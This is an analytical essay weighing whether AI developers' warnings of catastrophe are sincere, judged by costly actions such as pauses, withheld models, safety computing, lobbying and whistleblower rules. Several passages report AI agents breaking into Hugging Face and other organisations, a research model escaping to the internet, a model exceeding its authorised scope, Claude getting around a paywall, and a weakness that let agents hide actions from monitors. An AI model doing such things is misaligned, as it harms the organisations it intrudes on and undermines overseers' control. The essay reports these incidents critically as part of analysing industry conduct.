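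Anthropic has a reasonable defence. A prospectus tells investors how they might lose money, and human extinction would make their other investments worthless too. No measurement supports Hubinger's 10%, so printing such a figure would give false precision to a guess. Anthropic also did not conceal the estimates, since anyone could read them elsewhere.

Amodei's emphasis shifted only slightly with the audience. In the video for investors, he said that AI could bring "an age of miracles", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), and that Anthropic had to manage its risks carefully. On the day the shares began trading, he named loss of control among the dangers and said that "the most difficult safety work lies ahead of us", the Hindustan Times reported.

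### Warnings as advertising

Many critics think the warnings serve the companies' interests. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI developers with cigarette makers, who cast doubt on evidence of present harm. He argues that AI executives draw attention to a future harm, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and makes the developers seem like the only people who can control what they build.

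Kayser-Bril's main evidence is the timing. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Musk and others signed a call for a moratorium on new language models, but none of these executives observed one. In September, the president of the European Commission repeated the extinction statement and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril doubts that anyone planned this in a secret meeting. He thinks executives probably just noticed which story worked.

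Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* that proclaiming a technology could destroy civilisation "implicitly certifies its immense power" and therefore its market value. A warning about AI can thus also promote it, unlike a warning about a weak dam. Anthropic also courts business customers by stressing how seriously it takes safety.

The nuclear industry offers a partial precedent, which shows that an industry will acknowledge the risk of catastrophe if doing so helps it get the law it wants. Kayser-Bril says that the nuclear industry always minimised this risk, but in the 1950s its executives admitted to Congress that a catastrophe was possible, to explain why they needed indemnity.

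If AI companies warn of catastrophe because it serves their commercial interests, their warnings should be strongest where they bring in the most money or ward off the most regulation. The record is mixed. Altman called for licensing in 2023, when it might have kept newcomers out, but by 2025 he opposed government approval and was more optimistic. That change counts against the explanation, because a company using fear to win favourable rules would have kept issuing warnings.

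Early warnings by people with nothing to sell are also evidence that the warnings did not begin as advertising. Advertising could still be a reason to continue them, because a belief that someone held sincerely in 2015 can become part of a sales pitch in 2026.

In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport compares AI developers to an imaginary Ford that announces its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, then says it can do nothing because less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that AI companies must stop at once and try to stop everyone else if they believe their own warnings, and that otherwise they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

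The argument is weakened by leaving out a position that many developers claim to hold. A director who thinks there is a 15% chance that AI kills everyone if his company stops developing it, and a 12% chance if the company continues and sets an example, could carry on without hypocrisy. This defence doesn't apply to Ford in Newport's example, because a truck that Ford leaves in the factory endangers nobody, whatever its competitors do. But the defence depends entirely on the three-point difference, and the director has a financial interest in believing that the difference is real.

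### Warnings as sincere belief

The simplest explanation is that the people who warn of catastrophe are afraid of it. If so, they probably started warning before they had anything to gain, and will probably continue when doing so harms their interests.

Public warnings of catastrophe can hurt an AI developer's business and weaken its defence in court. The journalist Cade Metz recounts in *Genius Makers* that Mark Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 and tried to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook might harm the world. Zuckerberg evidently expected such talk to hurt business. Advocacy groups are now suing developers, alleging that they knowingly built dangerous models, and a public warning helps a plaintiff show that the developer knew of the danger. Developers therefore get conflicting advice from securities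 lawyers, who want every danger in the prospectus, and defence lawyers, who would rather not have it in writing.

Public hostility could harm AI developers more. Luccioni and LaCroix report that most Americans oppose building more data centres and that several governments have halted construction. They think public panic helps the companies by reinforcing the idea that AI is all-powerful. But a developer that can't get enough computing power can't train its next model, and Anthropic lists opposition to data centres among its risks. Most of the opposition concerns water and electricity, so talk of extinction isn't its main cause.

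Hubinger's remarks are the best single piece of evidence that AI developers' warnings are sincere. About ten weeks before a record share sale, Hubinger, a senior employee at Anthropic, said the company had no plan for making superintelligence safe. A marketing department might have welcomed a claim that the company's models were powerful enough to be dangerous, but it would not have wanted this announcement.

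Sincere estimates of catastrophic risk can still be wrong. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone has more reason than most to work on alignment at Anthropic, just as people who were optimistic about housing may have chosen careers in mortgage securities. High estimates among Anthropic's staff therefore partly reflect who applies for the jobs. Researchers whose status depends on a problem may also come to overestimate it.

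Amodei has compared the AI industry with the makers of cigarettes and opioids, and urged developers to avoid repeating those companies' behaviour by being open about the dangers of their products, according to Madhyamam's *Anthropic CEO warns AI industry against repeating tobacco and opioid playbook*. The comparison is fair as far as concealment goes, but openness does not make a dangerous product safer. Smokers also choose to smoke, whereas the risk of an AI catastrophe would extend to people who never use an AI model.

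### Distant dangers and present ones

Companies might also speak freely about distant dangers, such as superintelligence, but be evasive about current harm. Warning that a future model might cause extinction doesn't expose a company to lawsuits or require it to withdraw a product, but admitting that today's model has injured particular people can lead to both.

Elon Musk has warned for more than a decade that AI could cause human extinction. But in early 2026, when regulators were investigating Grok's images, he said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors that it had made. One research group estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images, a much broader category.

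Anthropic fits the description less well. Its prospectus mentions cyberattacks that criminals have already carried out with AI, and it cites recent security incidents as examples of what autonomous systems can do, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. In the September draft, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" but gave no spending figure, although it had said that month that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in a sample week in July.

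Amodei has also warned about the near future. In September 2026 he said that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. As with Bailey Willis in Los Angeles, if the date passes quietly, people may conclude that the danger itself was imaginary.

For *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Among the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, so they were far more likely to acknowledge a present harm than a distant one.

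The sample Saeri and colleagues chose in December 2025 leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers that warn most, because neither had listed shares. Few of the 200 companies build general-purpose models, and one or two could shift the percentages noticeably. A company can also acknowledge that AI may discriminate without admitting how often its own product does.

### What developers say about themselves

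Almost no company in the study acknowledged the danger of racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety, or of power concentrating among those who control it, though experts had rated both among the most severe risks. The five risks that companies acknowledged most often included weapons and cyberattacks, for which someone else is usually responsible. Many of the 200 companies are not racing to build AI, which explains some of the omissions. But a developer could similarly be candid about the dangers of AI in general and still underrate the danger that its own work adds.

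Anthropic's founders told investors that they started the company largely to help the world "realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that safety might not keep up. The founders can answer him only if their presence makes the race safer. If it mainly makes the race faster, the director who thought that staying in business cut the risk from 15% to 12% is wrong, because staying in business raises the risk.

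Researchers could look for this bias by asking staff at each developer how likely their own company's models are to cause a catastrophe, and how likely each competitor's are. If every group rated its own company the safest, at most one group could be right. Comparing overall estimates by employer would reveal less, because worried people may seek out certain employers. Questioning the same employees before and after they changed jobs would be more informative, although someone who left in anger might exaggerate the danger of their old company's work.

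## What AI developers do when caution costs money

People who profit from a danger may not describe it honestly, so it helps to look at what they spend money on. A *costly signal* is an action that reveals a belief because it requires a sacrifice that someone without the belief would not make. The economist Michael Spence introduced the idea in 1973 with the example of education. A degree can show an employer that a worker is able, even if the worker learned nothing useful, as long as less able people would find the degree too hard to get.

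Suppose an accident would cost an AI developer $200 billion. Delaying its next model for safety work would cost $2 billion and halve the chance of the accident. The table shows what a worried and an unworried developer would each gain by delaying.

| | Puts the chance at 4% | Puts the chance at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside reacts | gains $2 billion | loses $1.9 billion |
| The delay also wins $3 billion of goodwill | gains $5 billion | gains $1.1 billion |
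| Carrying on would cost $5 billion in lost customers and official penalties | gains $7 billion | gains $3.1 billion |

The delay distinguishes the two developers only in the first row. In the second, the publicity makes up for the cost of the delay, and in the third, an incident has left the company little choice. A failure to delay is also ambiguous, because even the worried developer would carry on if a delay cost $6 billion in customers lost to rivals.

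### Pauses and withheld models

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in 2026 that they could have continued.

| When | What the developer held back | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: general release of its model Mythos | The model's abilities |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI: some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | A break-in by its agents, and the abilities of its next model, Astra |
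| Announced 31 August | Anthropic: some cybersecurity tests and riskier training | Break-ins by its own models |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training of its most capable models | A research model's escape to the internet |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's behaviour in internal tests |
| November to January | Anthropic: the start of training for its next model | No incident, according to Amodei |

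OpenAI's August pause came after its agents broke out of a test environment in July and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI insisted that its new measures were not simply a reaction to this, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But almost any company would have paused some work after such an embarrassment, so the pause, like a warning in a prospectus, is very weak evidence of how worried OpenAI was.

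The pause was also narrower than some headlines implied. OpenAI's policy team wrote that it was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products" (OpenAI). The lasting expenses are better evidence that the company's caution is sincere. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated its new monitoring would add 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and said that stricter security had caused significant costs and delays. A company that only wanted to look careful for a month would prefer a short pause to a continuing expense, although it could quietly cut the monitoring later.

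OpenAI had already slowed Astra's development by 7 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, and that a White House official said the company had volunteered news of the delay. This makes the delay a somewhat better signal than the training pause. But OpenAI began to release the model less than four weeks later.

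September's pause, which again followed an incident, lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI more, because it had planned to sell the model from October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Such a model is dangerous, but it is also a bad product, because a business that has read about an AI agent deleting another company's databases will not want one that exceeds its instructions. A developer with no fear of catastrophe might therefore have shelved it too.

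Anthropic's best example of costly caution is its Mythos model. In October Amodei wrote that the company had held it back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post on techtrenches.dev. No incident had forced the delay. The estimate is Amodei's own, though, and calling a model too dangerous for the public also advertises it. Anthropic also suspended its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, but Washington required that, so it is not evidence of the company's beliefs.

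### What six weeks cost

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents". He called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

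If the next model would earn an extra $20 billion a year, a six-week delay would cost about $2.3 billion. But Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise added roughly $200 billion to the company's market value. If investors were rewarding the delay, it gained the company far more than it cost.

Investors probably were not rewarding the delay itself, or at least not much. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said in its October prospectus that it was delaying the training of a new model by more than a month for security reasons. This was apparently the same delay, so attentive investors already knew about it. techtrenches.dev adds that the index company MSCI was including Anthropic's shares in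 its global indexes at that day's close, which forces index funds to buy. We therefore can't tell from the price rise whether the delay was costly.

It is also hard to check that the delay happened as described, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company would have been refining existing models at that point anyway. Another thought that an employee would expose a sham. The prospectus offers some reassurance, because a false statement in it could bring lawsuits.

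Staff transfers would be harder to fake in front of colleagues. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Anthropic loses the work these people would have done to improve its next model, whatever happens to the share price.

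Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides for itself which research qualifies. The wait probably slows the company only a little, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new one would make them 20% faster, they lose a little under three days' progress. On the same assumption, they would lose 12 to 18 days under the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to impose on every developer.

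All of this happened while money was plentiful. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) proposes a harder test: whether the people who can stop a release would keep that authority after the company missed a revenue target. Anthropic had just raised more than $81 billion, so nobody has yet seen the result.

### Promises, computing power and releases

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its means of controlling them. It removed this promise in February 2026, reasoning that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe. A promise to pause costs a developer no money until the condition is met, and Anthropic withdrew its promise when its models were becoming powerful enough to meet that condition.

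Anthropic changed its policy openly and took the criticism, and it later delayed a training run without any promise obliging it to. This supports a more charitable reading, since a cynical company could have kept the promise for publicity and decided each time that the condition had not been met. But Anthropic had still replaced a condition that outsiders could quote with the judgement of people who profit from continuing.

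The share of computing power a developer gives to safety is a useful measure because computing is its scarcest resource. Anthropic's share was about 6% in one week in July, which seems small for a company whose chief executive puts the chance of disaster at 10% or more. The figure is less damning than it looks because some safety research needs more thought than computing, one week may not be typical, and the company chose to publish the number. Still, Anthropic could have doubled its safety computing by giving up about a sixteenth of the computing it used for everything else.

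A larger commitment to safety is not necessarily more reliable. In 2023 OpenAI said it would give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team.

Product releases barely slowed. On 12 September, Amodei published his first call for the industry to pace itself, and ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. It released two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Critics see hypocrisy in this, but Amodei had asked for a coordinated slowdown, and Opus 5.5 must have been almost finished when he wrote. The cost of caution fell on later revenue, because Anthropic delayed a model that would have earned money in 2027 and released the ones that could earn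 money immediately.

Two days after the call to slow down, sources told Primack that Anthropic would probably still go public that year (*Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar*, 2026). Altman, by contrast, said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public until it could make confident claims about safety, because investors' expectations could put pressure on it during a dangerous period (Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private*, 2026). Waiting would be expensive for most companies, but OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so it could wait without running short of money. Private investors also have expectations, which could put similar pressure on the company.

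### Inspectors and binding rules

A firm that invites an inspector who can publish his findings is seeking information about its hazard rather than avoiding it. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, worked inside Anthropic from August to October. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI itself caused much of the acceleration. At OpenAI, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but the inspectors had not verified this.

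These findings were awkward enough to make the inspections credible. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to techtrenches.dev. Both companies had promised evaluators employee-like access, but Mowshowitz judges in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has fully provided it, because they also have trade secrets to protect.

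Supporting a law that also binds competitors is usually cheaper than acting alone. In October Politico reported that Anthropic had shown congressional offices a draft bill. It would let the government ask a court to block a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls.

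These numbers are quite ordinary, though Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects to how high they are. A bipartisan draft from June used the same ones to define catastrophic risk, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The word "imminent" is more of a problem. A 1% chance of killing a million people is an enormous risk, but a judge might not call it imminent, and then the government would have to wait until the danger was nearly certain. The proof-of-harm rule has much the same problem.

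Anthropic's draft would also allow developers to pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. In the experiments with advisers, though, a flat fee did not remove the bias.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws. In June Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong law. After the draft leaked, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that any override should be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and that the company would revise the wording, as quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. On 30 November Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly set minimum standards and leave states free to go further. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought even the October draft offered more than other leading developers had,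 though less than a rival bill already before the House.

### Money in the midterm elections

Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants light federal regulation of AI, spent at least $54 million on the 2026 elections. Public First, a network that wants stricter rules, spent over $63 million. Both figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

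OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, making them among its largest donors. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025. On the other side, Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that none of the money went to elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Such a condition has limited effect, because a gift that covers one expense frees other money for the rest.

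The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. In November, Public First's candidates won 10 of 17 congressional races. Leading the Future's candidates won at least 41 of 48, but many of those seats were safe.

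Brockman gave his own money to a group that had tried to defeat a politician who wrote a safety law. The gift doesn't prove that he thinks AI is safe, since he could fear a catastrophe and still believe that differing state laws would slow American companies without making anyone safer. On 30 November he and Altman also signed a statement that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. The statement contained no threshold or timetable, and signing it was free, unlike the donation.

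### Telling people about the break-ins

A company that discovers its AI agents have entered someone else's system has to decide whom to tell. Admitting the break-in invites lawsuits and investigations, so prompt disclosure can be a costly signal, unless the victim is about to announce it anyway.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI could hardly have kept this quiet, because Hugging Face was already investigating. OpenAI published a technical report in August, alongside reports by METR and Redwood. According to Fortune (2026), the agents had also entered four other services, which OpenAI still had not named when it announced its pause on 18 August. The services may have preferred to stay anonymous.

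OpenAI then reviewed its models' past activity, and by 23 October it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Most of these notices seem to have been voluntary. They also show that OpenAI had been running agents without knowing everything they did, which probably explains much of its earlier silence.

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, and it reported a fourth case in September. In its prospectus, it described incidents lasting between 10 and 34 hours, blamed a testing partner for leaving the models connected to the internet, and said it had notified everyone affected. These mostly appear to be the incidents Anthropic had already announced, with more detail added, although Hindustan Times calls them previously undisclosed. The day before it published the prospectus,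 the company also disclosed that Claude had got around a paywall to read aggregate voter counts in Georgia, an incident it could have kept quiet at little risk.

Anthropic made its first announcement more than three months after the earliest of these break-ins. This delay is damning if the company knew and waited, but less so if it found the early cases only when it went looking for them. Counting announcements can therefore mislead, because a developer that searches its records and tells 100 organisations will look worse than one that never searches.

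California law requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But the definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk, so developers may not have to report a break-in that hurts nobody.

### What staff may say

Outsiders often depend on employees to learn whether a delay was real or when a company found out about a break-in. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. They could not reveal that the promise existed, and those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. While these terms applied, silence from former staff was almost no evidence that they were satisfied.

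When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. Vox published the terms of the agreement in May 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known that employees who refused to sign could lose their shares, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise. Kokotajlo eventually kept his shares, but he did not know he would when he refused, so his refusal is strong evidence of what he believed. In July 2024 one of Anthropic's founders acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar promises, and said the company would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

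In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter claiming a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They asked developers to stop banning criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way of reporting concerns, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. Six of the signatories stayed anonymous, which suggests they did not yet feel safe speaking openly.

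Since January 2026, California has barred large AI developers from punishing employees responsible for safety who report a serious danger from catastrophic risk to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. These developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports. The law does not protect employees who take the same concerns to a newspaper, although protection for doing so was the letter's boldest request. The bipartisan federal draft from June would protect employees nationwide, but Congress has not passed it.

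Resigning is still the clearest way for employees to speak out. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for very capable AI, left in October 2024 (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). He said it was hard to be impartial about an organisation while being part of it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested, and in November he spoke at a protest outside the company's offices.

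Coxon's decision is good evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right. It is also weak evidence about his former colleagues. Hubinger shares much of his fear and stayed because he thinks he can do more about the danger from inside, but someone who stays for the money could give the same explanation.

### Would stopping alone help?

Developers give several reasons for not stopping. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also work on safety (OpenAI). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks the world will need powerful AI to defend itself against rogue agents, though he calls racing forward at all costs "absurd" (quoted by Willison, 2026). Developers rely most on the argument that a careful developer that stops will hand the lead to a less careful one.

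One commenter on StanislavKrym's post used rough numbers to illustrate how Anthropic could lower the risk of disaster by staying in the AI race. The commenter assumed an 80% chance of a good outcome if Anthropic builds the decisive system, a 60% chance if anyone else does, and a 30% chance that Anthropic gets there first. Under those assumptions, the risk of disaster is 34% if Anthropic stays in the race (0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 40%) and 40% if it leaves.

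But if Anthropic's presence makes the other developers hurry enough to add more than six points to everyone's risk, Anthropic should leave. Amodei concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks the company's good example outweighs this, but nobody has measured either effect.

A short delay might make sense even if leaving would be a mistake. Suppose six weeks of safety work reduces the risk from Anthropic's own system from 20% to 17%, but the delay lowers its chance of being first from 30% to 27%. The overall risk still falls slightly, from 34% to 33.8%, and it falls further if rivals can use the results of the safety work. A developer that decides against stopping for good still has to decide how long to pause.

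Amodei's other reason for not stopping is that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A joint six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of that lead, so the Americans would still be ahead. China's progress is therefore no reason for Anthropic to race OpenAI.

Events in 2026 only partly tested AI developers' fear that pausing would make them fall behind. OpenAI began releasing Astra sixteen days after announcing its August pause, so it did not lose its place among the leaders by pausing. But Anthropic was holding back some of its training at about the same time, and neither company has shown what happens to a developer that pauses for months while its rivals continue.

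Amodei also believes that rivals copy good practices because recruits tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. OpenAI did follow Anthropic in promising to admit embedded evaluators. If developers imitate one another this readily, a pause might spread too, and stopping alone would be less futile than the companies claim. But a pause costs much more than admitting evaluators, so rivals have less reason to copy it.

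Anthropic gave up little when it said in June that any general pause would need the other leading developers to take part (Scientific American). A blog post, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), points out that Anthropic's billions in revenue would keep coming in while its competitors paused.

Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out. TEPCO's managers would presumably also have built a seawall if they had come to believe that the tsunami would happen. The promise would be more credible if Anthropic said in advance which test result would change its mind, and let someone else run the test.
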